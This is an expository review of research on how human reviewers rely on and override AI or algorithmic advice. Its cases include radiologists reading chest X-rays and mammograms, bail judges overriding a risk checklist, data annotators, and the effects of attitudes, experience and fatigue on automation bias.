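Years of experience are only a rough guide to skill, so Yu and colleagues also measured skill directly, using each radiologist's error without AI. When they measured skill and benefit on the same cases, regression to the mean produced a clear but false link, in which radiologists appeared to gain 0.357 points from AI for every extra point of unaided error. The same effect makes the study of 50 mammogram readers harder to interpret.

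Imagine two equally good radiologists whose true error is 10, with or without AI. One has bad luck on her unaided cases and scores 12, while the other has good luck and scores 8. With AI, both score about 10. The first seems to be a weak radiologist who gained 2 points and the second a strong one who lost 2, though the AI did nothing for either. If the true benefit has no relation to skill, the false slope is

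chance variance / (true variance + chance variance).

It is 1 when all the differences in measured skill are luck, as in this example, and 0.5 when half of their variance is.

Split sampling removes the problem by measuring skill and benefit on different cases. Yu and colleagues set aside one case at a time, measured the radiologist's skill on her other unaided cases, and used her unaided reading of the set-aside case only to measure the benefit. Luck on that case then cannot affect her skill score. Luck on the other cases still can, which makes a real slope between skill and benefit look flatter than it is, and they corrected for this separately.

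| Unaided error | Benefit measured on the same cases | Benefit measured on separate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.148 | −0.254 |
| Second lowest | 0.078 | −0.205 |
| Middle | 0.661 | 0.590 |
| Second highest | 0.979 | 0.301 |
| Highest | 0.409 | −0.419 |

The best radiologists seem to lose more than a point on the same cases, but most of that loss disappears on separate cases, and the slope is no longer statistically significant. The estimates for the radiologists with the highest errors are very imprecise in both columns.

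Skill did strongly predict accuracy with AI. Radiologists who were better without the AI were generally still better with it.

### The AI's own errors

The AI's accuracy on each case mattered far more than anything about the radiologist. Radiologists improved by 0.679 points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the experts' average, but got worse by 16.845 points when it was off by more than 80. Predictions that were too high did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from these results, because the AI's worst errors may fall on unusual cases that are difficult for other reasons.

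The AI's largest errors were also very rare, affecting only 371 readings, compared with 176,130 in the range where the AI was most accurate. A loss of 16.8 points on those 371 readings lowers the overall average by less than 0.04 points. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a radiologist's average benefit about how she performs when the AI is badly wrong.

### A second look at skill

Failing to find a link does not show that none exists. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalyzed the data from all 227 radiologists, also using split sampling, and counted an answer as right if it fell on the same side of 50% as the experts' average. On this measure, average accuracy rose slightly with AI, from 90.09% to 90.61%. Radiologists whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher improved by 0.34 percentage points less, a difference that just missed statistical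 significance (*p* = 0.052).

The link between accuracy and improvement became clearer when Martin added calibration, meaning how closely a person's average confidence matches her accuracy. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time and 90% confident on average is perfectly calibrated by this measure. Radiologists with higher accuracy improved by 0.69 points less per standard deviation when calibration was held equal (*p* = 0.005), while those with better calibration improved by 0.49 points more when accuracy was held equal (*p* = 0.026). Someone who knows how reliable her own judgement is would plausibly also know better when to take advice. More accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated, which partly hid the effect of accuracy when Martin looked at it alone.

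These effects are large compared with the average improvement of 0.52 points. A radiologist with average calibration whose accuracy is one standard deviation above the mean would be expected to lose about 0.2 points with AI. But the calibration result loses significance under two other reasonable measures of calibration. In a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to approximate the one Yu and colleagues used, both links keep the same direction but neither is significant. The two analyses are therefore compatible. Weaker radiologists probably gain somewhat more from AI, but the difference is hard to detect even with 140 people.

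### Experiments in which experience mattered

Experience seems to matter much more when researchers deliberately give people wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did this in the mammogram experiment described earlier (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI. The first ten were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists were 81.3% accurate when the suggestion was correct and 24.8% accurate when it was wrong, and were misled almost as easily as inexperienced ones.

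The accuracy of the least and most experienced radiologists differed by less than 3 percentage points when the advice was right and by nearly 26 when it was wrong. Most of the protection against wrong advice came only at the highest level of experience, and even those radiologists erred more than half the time when the advice was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the AI was simulated, so the figures do not apply directly to clinical practice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show who would have done better without AI.

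A smaller study did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

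Outside medicine, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* varied the quality of the AI. He hired 181 recruiters, who each read 44 job applications and judged whether the candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked either without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and he told them how accurate it was. He theorized that people check less when the AI seems reliable, because checking takes effort. Recruiters without AI spent an average of 20 seconds on each application. As he expected, those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer than that, while those with the 85% AI spent no longer.

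The effect on accuracy depended on experience. The table shows the gain in percentage points over similar recruiters without AI.

| AI's accuracy | Less experienced recruiters | More experienced recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| About 75% | +0.4 | +3.1 |
| About 85% | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| Over 99% | +16.8 | +10.9 |

Compared with less experienced recruiters, more experienced ones gained more from the weakest AI and less from the near-perfect one. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that they were more willing to depart from the AI's advice, which helps only if the advice is sometimes wrong. The pattern is plausible, but even the largest gap between the groups, 5.9 points with the near-perfect AI, could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 3.8 points.

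The experiment's best-known result, that people do better with the worse AI, is also weakly supported. Recruiters made slightly more correct decisions with the 75% accurate AI than with the 85% accurate one, but the difference was far from significant (*p* = 0.52). It was borderline significant only on a scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% AI reached only about 74% accuracy, so they would have done much better by following it every time. The instructions also described the better AI more favorably, and Collins suspects that this wording influenced recruiters more than the accuracy figures did.

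### Reconciling the results

The medical literature as a whole is just as mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Nine found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts, six that it helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more. A count like this treats a study that was too small to detect a difference the same as one that showed there was none. Newer results tend to show larger gains for novices. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), for instance, junior pathologists gained 12.5 points and senior pathologists gained 4.4. Two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed found that experts were less likely than non-experts to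 follow wrong advice from AI.

Much of the disagreement goes away once average benefit is separated from resistance to wrong advice. A person's average benefit is

(share of advice that is right × gain from right advice) − (share that is wrong × loss from wrong advice).

Experts have less to gain from correct AI advice, since they often know the answer already, and less to lose from wrong advice. Suppose a junior reader's accuracy rises by 5 points when the AI is right and falls by 30 when it is wrong, while a senior reader's rises by 3 and falls by 12.

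| AI's accuracy | Junior's average benefit | Senior's average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +3.25 | +2.25 |
| 90% | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 80% | −2 | 0 |

The same two people would produce all three results that Jackson and colleagues counted, depending only on how good the AI is. Dell'Acqua's recruiters fit this pattern at the two extremes, since the less experienced gained more from the near-perfect AI and the more experienced gained more from the weakest. At 90% accuracy, a study of average benefit would find that experience does not matter, even though the junior loses two and a half times as much as the senior whenever the AI is wrong. Something similar may have happened with the chest X-rays. Yu and colleagues tested whether experience predicts average benefit, which does not show whether senior radiologists were better at resisting the AI's worst errors.

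Seniority is also a poor measure of skill at a particular task. Dell'Acqua classed recruiters as experienced if they agreed that they had considerable experience. Without AI, these recruiters were right 73.2% of the time and the others 69.9%, a small difference between groups meant to represent experts and novices. In medicine, Jackson and colleagues found that studies usually defined experts by years of practice or level of training, but someone with 20 years in radiology may have spent little of that time on chest X-rays.

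Differences between radiologists also persist in routine work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at a large hospital system. They agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans it marked clear but only 84% of those it flagged. Female radiologists were 6 percentage points less likely than male radiologists to override a flag, though override rates alone do not show who was the better reviewer.

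Without a reliable predictor, Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response to the AI directly, on cases like those she will see in practice. If she read enough cases, this would give a fair estimate of her average benefit, but a poor estimate of how often she catches serious AI errors, since ordinary cases contain so few of them. A hospital could add deliberately wrong suggestions, as Dratsch and colleagues did, but it would need many. A reader who catches 5 out of 12 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

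## Bail judges: who improves on an algorithm by overriding it

After an arrest in the United States, a bail judge decides whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail until the case ends. Many courts give the judge an algorithm's recommendation, which the judge can override. Bail courts handle so many cases that researchers can study overrides without planting wrong recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies overrides using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the study in 2025, with the same main findings.

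The law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The algorithm is a checklist that adds up points for factors such as earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommends detention for the roughly 16% of defendants most likely to face a new arrest and release for everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins. The report judges receive also contains facts that the algorithm does not use, such as the details of the charge, homelessness and signs of mental illness. Judges usually decide from this report alone, before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes.

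These judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

### Estimating misconduct that nobody could observe

A judge may override the algorithm only because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, which reveals nothing about how well she predicts misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80% of defendants, they ask what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores:

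effect of her discretion = misconduct rate among those she released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released.

A positive number means that she did worse than the algorithm.

The second rate is hard to measure because some people the algorithm would have released were in jail, where they could not miss court or commit a new offense. Leaving them out would bias the comparison if judges had detained the riskiest people at each score. Without an estimate of how many detained defendants would have committed misconduct, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0%, if all the defendants would have, to 98%, if none would have.

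The solution relies on how the court assigns cases. Judges work rotating shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, the choice of judge is close to random. Once the analysis adjusts for shifts, the judges have similar defendants, so differences in their results reflect their decisions.

Angelova and colleagues take all defendants at or below a certain risk score. For each of 62 judges, they plot the share she released against the misconduct rate among those she released. They draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone in the group would have no missing outcomes, so the line at that point estimates the misconduct rate of the whole group. For the 84.5% of defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimate is 13.8%.

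Repeating this at other risk scores gives a misconduct rate of 11.5% for the 69.4% of defendants with the lowest scores and 14.7% for all defendants. Joining the estimates gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate in that range. Suppose a judge releases 84.5% of defendants and 16.2% of them commit misconduct. Her discretion has raised the rate by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm's at the same release rate. She has also done worse than chance, because releasing 84.5% of defendants at random would give 14.7%, the rate for all defendants.

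### Overrides that made decisions worse

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the mean rate of 15.9%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. In the raw results, only 76% did worse, but chance variation makes some weak judges look good, and the estimate corrects for this. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than random release.

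At least 74% of judges still do worse than the algorithm when the researchers count only missed court dates, weight offenses by their cost to society, or look separately at defendants of different races, ages and levels of education.

The comparison with random release is much less certain, with estimates ranging from 14% to 92% depending on the method, the kind of misconduct and the group of defendants. In the main estimates, 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, and 15.9% of the released ones did. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have, which is odd because they averaged about 16 earlier arrests, compared with about 8 for the released ones. If the true figure for all defendants were 16.7%, which is within the margin of error, about 20% of the detained would have committed misconduct, and the judges would look better than random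 release on average.

Most of these judges would have done better to accept the algorithm's ranking of defendants than to override it. Their oversight failed because they intervened, which is a less familiar problem than a reviewer approving everything. As the example of the ten recommendations showed, a high override rate is not evidence of good oversight, and in this city it had no significant relation to a judge's performance.

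### What the better judges did differently

To find out what distinguished the better judges, Angelova and colleagues separated the 62 judges into two groups. The first group had 19 judges, each with an estimated probability below 90% of doing worse than the algorithm. This standard is generous, so the 19 probably include several judges who do worse than the algorithm. Together, the 19 had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, and the other 43 had a rate 3.5 points above it.

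The two groups were similar in gender, race and party registration, and experience predicted performance no better than it had for chest X-rays. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the 19. The researchers tested eight characteristics, so one such result could be due to chance, but the link was stronger when they used each judge's estimated performance instead of the two groups.

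Both groups responded similarly to the facts that the algorithm uses. To show this, the researchers built a statistical model of each group that predicted its release decisions from those facts alone. Both models did slightly worse than the algorithm. The 19 better judges did 1.7 points better than their model, while the other 43 did 2.8 points worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how they used other information.

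The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone, neither of which predicts misconduct very well. In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, the better ones gave less weight to race and more to mental health, drug problems and money when deciding whether to require a payment for release. They were also 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision. These conditions may prevent misconduct. If so, part of the better judges' advantage comes from the conditions they set rather than from predicting whom to release.

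Recent events also affected the groups differently. Judges sometimes heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and the case provided almost no information about later defendants. Even so, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The difference between the groups is just short of statistically significant (*p* = 0.064). Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and under 1 point for white defendants. If the pattern is real, a judge's overrides are less reliable in some periods than her long-run average would suggest.

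### Judges who respond differently to the same recommendation

Judges also differ in how readily they follow a recommendation. Before June 2011, bail judges in Kentucky could hear over the phone whether a checklist rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. The checklist stayed the same, but a new law then recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

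*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law recommended nothing. The reform raised release without money bail by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. Part of the rise could be because the reform also required judges to hear the risk rating, which had been optional. Albright (2025) separated the two effects and found that the recommendation alone made such releases 30–40% more common for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

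Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that only lenient mistakes are visible, since nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. A judge who follows a lenient recommendation can share the blame for a mistake with the legislature. This explanation fits the evidence, but Albright did not observe judges' motives directly.

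The 2024 version also found that the reform increased release without money bail more for white defendants (17.5 percentage points) than for Black defendants (9.4 points). Most of the gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When the analysis allowed for each judge's own response, the gap shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

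A racial gap can arise this way even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 defendants. The first, whose defendants are 5% Black, raises her rate of lenient decisions by 20 percentage points for everyone. The second, whose defendants are 40% Black, raises hers by 5 points for everyone. Across both judges, the rate then rises by 14.2 points for white defendants and 6.7 points for Black defendants.

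It is less clear why the judges responded differently. The link with the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant once Albright accounts for whether a county is rural, and the main text of the 2025 version leaves out the analysis by race. Albright also did not test whether the judges who followed the recommendation less often than others made better decisions.

### Discretion for everyone, for nobody or by track record

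Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy is right for all reviewers. Their figures allow a rough comparison of three policies. Under each policy, when a judge has no discretion, the algorithm chooses whom to release but keeps to her usual release rate.

| Judges who may override | Misconduct rate compared with the algorithm alone |
|---|---|
| All 62 | +2.4 points |
| None | 0 |
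| Only the 19 better judges | −0.3 points |

The last figure is small because the 19 judges heard only 21% of the cases, and 0.21 × −1.5 is about −0.3. Letting only those 19 judges override the algorithm, instead of all judges, would lower the misconduct rate by 2.7 points, all of it from ending the other judges' overrides. Ending all overrides would lower it nearly as much, by 2.4 points.

Even the −0.3 is probably too optimistic. The researchers used the same cases to pick the 19 judges and to measure their performance, so regression to the mean would shrink the judges' advantage in future cases. Some of it should last, though. When the researchers used the first half of each judge's cases to predict the second half, each predicted point of difference from the algorithm corresponded to an actual difference of 0.69 points (standard error 0.27).

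On misconduct alone, granting judges discretion based on their track record is only slightly better than granting none. A stronger reason to do it is that it keeps some people who can use facts the checklist lacks. A court could also add those facts to the algorithm, or train the other judges to use them, as Angelova and colleagues suggest. Software that assigns each case to a particular person would be a more fine-grained alternative.

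### How long a track record takes

Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to rate individual judges. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases and released about 500 people in three and a half years. If the true misconduct rate among those released was 16%, chance alone could move the measured rate by 3.2 points in either direction, which is twice the average advantage of the 19 better judges. Narrowing that margin to 1.5 points would take about 2,300 releases, or about 15 years at the same pace. Busier judges would reach that number sooner, but a judge's skill may change in the meantime.

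The worst judges are easier to identify than the best. A judge whose misconduct rate is 6 points above the algorithm's stands out after an average caseload, while one whose rate is 1.5 points below it may just be lucky. The court also has to choose a default for the many judges in between. In this city the default should probably be no discretion to override, since most judges did worse than the algorithm.

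A judge who loses the power to override the algorithm also stops adding to her record. The court could still ask her to write down what she would have decided. It could then see what people do when the algorithm releases them and she would have detained them. But if the algorithm detains someone she would have released, the outcome stays unknown, so the same missing-data problem returns for these disagreements.

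### What a misconduct rate leaves out

Misconduct is also an incomplete measure of a good bail decision because it leaves out the harm that jail does to defendants. McKay describes Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. White could not pay his $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. Two judges with equal release and misconduct rates may differ in how much such harm they cause, for example if one is more careful to release parents of young children.

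Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in the city they studied forbids judges to consider anything but the risk of misconduct. If some judges pursued other goals anyway, they still failed at their legal task, though perhaps not because they predicted poorly. Racial fairness does not seem to explain the results, because judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants with the same risk of misconduct. But a critic can accept all this and still think the law is too narrow.

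Even without overrides, someone would also have to decide how many people to release, because a risk score can't determine that. In Kentucky, about 90% of defendants qualified for the lenient recommendation, although judges had previously released only 32% without money bail. The legislature applied the recommendation to scores below 14 on the 24-point checklist, whereas limiting it to scores below 4 would have matched the judges' existing practice.

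## Data annotation: attitudes toward AI and the detection of its errors

Experience poorly predicted which radiologists gained from AI and which bail judges improved on an algorithm. A reviewer's attitude toward AI is another possible predictor, and an employer can measure it with a few survey questions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this predictor in data annotation, the labelling of material that developers use to train AI systems. An AI often suggests the labels, and people then correct them.

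In the experiment, 2,784 online workers in the United States each saw ten tables from company reports. A figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, "according to the AI", appeared above each table, and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. Experts had already established the right answers. The researchers wrote the figures themselves, without using an AI, so that they could control the errors, which included swapped digits and values from the wrong year.

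They also varied three features of the task at random, which gave eight groups. Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. Half began with three correct suggestions and half with three wrong ones. Half were told that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75.

Only the last seven tables counted toward the results, and four of their suggestions were wrong. Beck and colleagues measured each worker's accuracy and two error rates, and counted the suggestions she marked as wrong. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that she accepted, or one minus her catch rate. Overcorrection is the share of right suggestions that she rejected. A worker who rejects three of the four wrong suggestions and one of the three right ones has an accuracy of 71%, an undercorrection rate of 25% and an overcorrection rate of 33%.

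### Attitudes, demographics and task design

Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus significantly affected any of these measures. Workers who had to type in the correct value marked fewer suggestions as wrong. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). That gain disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. Perhaps some workers looked for the correct value and found that the AI's figure was right.

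Workers' attitudes toward AI were more informative. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. The half who viewed AI less favourably caught more wrong suggestions, rejected more right ones and were more accurate overall. The link between attitudes and accuracy held after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

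Beck and colleagues call attitudes toward AI the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics, but they show the size of the effect only in charts. Demographics also mattered, as workers over 35 accepted fewer wrong suggestions than younger ones, and men were more accurate than women. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like the half of surveyed workers who viewed AI more favourably. An employer who recruits without asking about attitudes may therefore get a workforce that tends to accept the AI's suggestions.

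Whether workers caught an error depended much more on the kind of error than on the design of the task. They caught 82% of swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong table cell, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Scepticism toward AI is unlikely to make up for not knowing the rules for counting emissions.

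### Why sceptics may only seem better

Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which favours workers inclined to reject. A worker who rejected all seven without looking would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for accepting them all.

Suppose a sceptic rejects 70% of the AI's wrong suggestions and 35% of its right ones, while an enthusiast rejects 60% and 25%. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the ability score that researchers used for mammogram readers, which is 0.35 for both people. They are equally good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but the sceptic needs less evidence before she rejects one. How often the AI errs determines which of them is more accurate.

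| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Sceptic's accuracy | Enthusiast's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 57% (as in the experiment) | 67.9% | 66.4% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 65.5% | 73.5% |

Accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but in many jobs a missed error does more harm than a needless rejection. When 10% of suggestions are wrong, the sceptic catches one more error per 100 suggestions than the enthusiast but also rejects nine more correct ones. She is the better reviewer only if a missed error does more than nine times as much harm as a needless rejection.

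### How well questionnaires predict behaviour

Researchers have written questionnaires for several dispositions that might affect reliance, including complacency potential, a tendency to monitor automated systems less closely than one should. The standard scale dates from the early 1990s, and its questions are about particular machines, such as whether respondents feel safer using a cash machine than a bank teller. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, wrote ten questions that do not depend on any one technology and gave them to 475 online workers. The questions formed two groups, one about using automation to reduce workload and one about monitoring it. Only the second group predicted how often people said they would check an automated system in imagined situations, with a correlation of 0.42 in magnitude. Both measures were self-reported,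 and the study did not observe anyone monitoring a real system.

Trust questionnaires have a similar limitation. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a three-question trust scale predicts intention to rely on a system, but neither a high nor a low score alone establishes good judgement. Studies that observed behaviour found at most moderate links between what people reported and what they did. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who accepted more wrong advice also reported more trust in AI for health care (a correlation of 0.35), but they may have trusted the AI more because they had just followed it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. It also reports negative correlations within the groups that saw different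 explanations, which makes the overall figure hard to interpret.

What could an employer do with a correlation of 0.35? Suppose she wants to find the half of her reviewers who accept the most wrong advice, and picks the half with the highest trust scores. If both measures follow a bell curve with correlation *r*, the share of her picks that are correct is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

or about 61%, compared with 50% if she tossed a coin. This may be useful for planning training, but it is a weak basis for deciding who may review alone. Need for cognition, which researchers also measure by questionnaire, has the mixed record described earlier.

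### Knowing a little about AI

Knowledge of AI might affect reliance separately from attitude. Horowitz and Kahn tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly*, 2024). Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

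Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid its advice, people who knew a little to follow it too readily, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as was warranted. They scored each participant's background in AI from quiz questions, exposure to AI through news and friends, and experience with programming and AI products. In their model, the chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The fall at the upper end is based on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1, and only 25 got both quiz questions fully right.

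Switching also measures reliance rather than overreliance, because about half of the recommendations were right. The results for participants who had done badly in the practice rounds are better evidence that knowledge helps. In this group, about 50% of switches corrected a mistake among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

Most participants had little reason to trust their own answers. In untimed practice they correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, and guessing would give 2.5. A person who is guessing loses nothing by following advice, so the results may not apply to reviewers who know their job.

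Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the others. Neither attitude toward AI nor background in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. Practice scores did not predict it either, although the cadets had scored much higher (77% correct against 52%).

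The cadets' answers also show why a single attitude score can mislead. They were more excited about AI than the others, but less inclined to believe it is more accurate than people. If a questionnaire combines both kinds of answer into one score, someone who likes AI and checks it carefully could score the same as someone who dislikes it but assumes it is right.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. The public's figures cover 1,592 rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds in which the AI gave any advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Keeping an answer that the AI has confirmed is not a rejection. If the reported rates are nevertheless right, the cadets were better at telling good advice from bad and did not just switch answers less often.

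### Doctors whose attitudes hardly mattered

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found almost no link between attitude and behaviour among 86 intensive-care doctors. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For some patients, they also saw an AI's recommended doses, which significantly shifted their prescriptions.

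Each doctor answered four questions beforehand about their attitude toward AI. Doctors with a more positive attitude chose doses very slightly closer to the AI's, but neither correlation between attitude and distance from the AI's dose was significant (−0.08 for fluid and −0.07 for the drug). The correlations between years of experience and that distance were 0.00 for fluid and −0.09 for the drug. The drug correlation was just significant (*p* = 0.047), but it was one of four tests and the researchers did not adjust for that.

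These results conflict less with the annotation experiment than they seem to. The *p*-values imply that each prescription is a separate data point in the correlations, with about six per doctor. Patients differ so much that a moderate link between a doctor's attitude and her average behaviour would look weak when measured this way. Distance from the AI's dose is also an imperfect measure of influence, since a doctor who chose the same dose might have done so anyway. There is no agreed correct dose for sepsis, so the study cannot show whether the doctors who stayed close to the AI were overrelying on it.

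### Teachers who doubted AI but let its harsh grades stand

People can also be sceptical of AI in general and still defer to it in a particular case. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to grade one student exercise each. The exercise had five answers, and a list showed which were correct. Every teacher also saw a recommended grade of 5 out of 10, which the researchers randomly labelled as coming from a colleague or from an AI. For half the teachers, the student had four correct answers and deserved an 8, so the recommendation was too harsh. For the rest, the student had one correct answer and deserved a 2, so the recommendation was too lenient.

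The main measure was the gap between the teacher's grade and the fair one. A teacher who left the recommendation unchanged had a gap of 3.

| Recommended grade | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

With the harsh grade, the AI label widened the gap by about 22% after adjustment for differences between the teachers, or 14% in the raw averages. With the lenient grade, the label made no significant difference, though the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

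In a survey at the end, the same teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade students and doubted that it was ethical. Yet they had deferred more to a harsh AI than to a harsh colleague. This effect was significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but not among older, less educated or less confident teachers. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that these differences between groups are uncertain.

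They attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human grader's even when the grade was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

### Telling detection from rejection

Every recommendation the teachers saw was wrong, so a teacher who ignored all advice would have done well. To find out whether sceptics detect more errors or just reject more suggestions, researchers need to give the same people both right and wrong advice, then compare how often they accept the wrong advice with how often they reject the right advice.

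Beck and colleagues collected data of this kind. About 300 workers fell into each quarter of the attitude scale, and each group judged roughly 1,200 wrong suggestions and 900 right ones. Sceptics are better at detecting errors if their catch rate exceeds enthusiasts' by clearly more than their overcorrection rate does. If sceptics simply rejected more suggestions, their accuracy in this experiment would rise by only one point for every seven points added to both rates, so a large lead in accuracy would also point to better detection.

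Researchers could run a stricter test by asking each reviewer to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely each suggestion is to be wrong. They could then set separate cut-offs for sceptics and enthusiasts so that both groups reject the same share of correct suggestions, and compare how many wrong ones each group catches. A set of tables without suggestions, which Beck and colleagues were unable to include, would show whether sceptics are simply better at reading tables.

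Some employers test reviewers with probe questions, which have a known answer and a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. These employers also need to distinguish reviewers who spot errors from those who reject suggestions whether or not they are right. They should therefore include many correct suggestions in the test, and score wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a suggestion by how much harm each mistake would do in the actual job.

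## Tired, hurried and older operators in studies of automated aids

A reviewer who does well on probe questions in the morning may do worse after ten hours of work, or when a queue of cases is waiting. Employers may also worry that older staff will defer to a computer too readily. Researchers have proposed that tired, hurried and older reviewers may all check an automated aid less because checking takes attention and they have less to spare. But they may also notice that they are struggling and try harder, so this explanation alone can't predict who will do worse.

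### Attention and checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency in monitoring automated systems and automation bias in the use of decision aids, which researchers had mostly studied separately. They concluded that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears when a person's manual tasks compete with an automated one for her attention. Neglecting the automated task does no harm until the automation fails. Complacency also affects experts, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

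A person may follow wrong advice because she does not look at the information that would contradict it, or because she looks but gives that information too little weight. Not looking is the same lapse as complacency. Fatigue and deadlines should mainly affect whether people look, because looking takes time and energy. A reviewer who looks at everything and still believes the computer needs a different remedy from one who is too busy to look.

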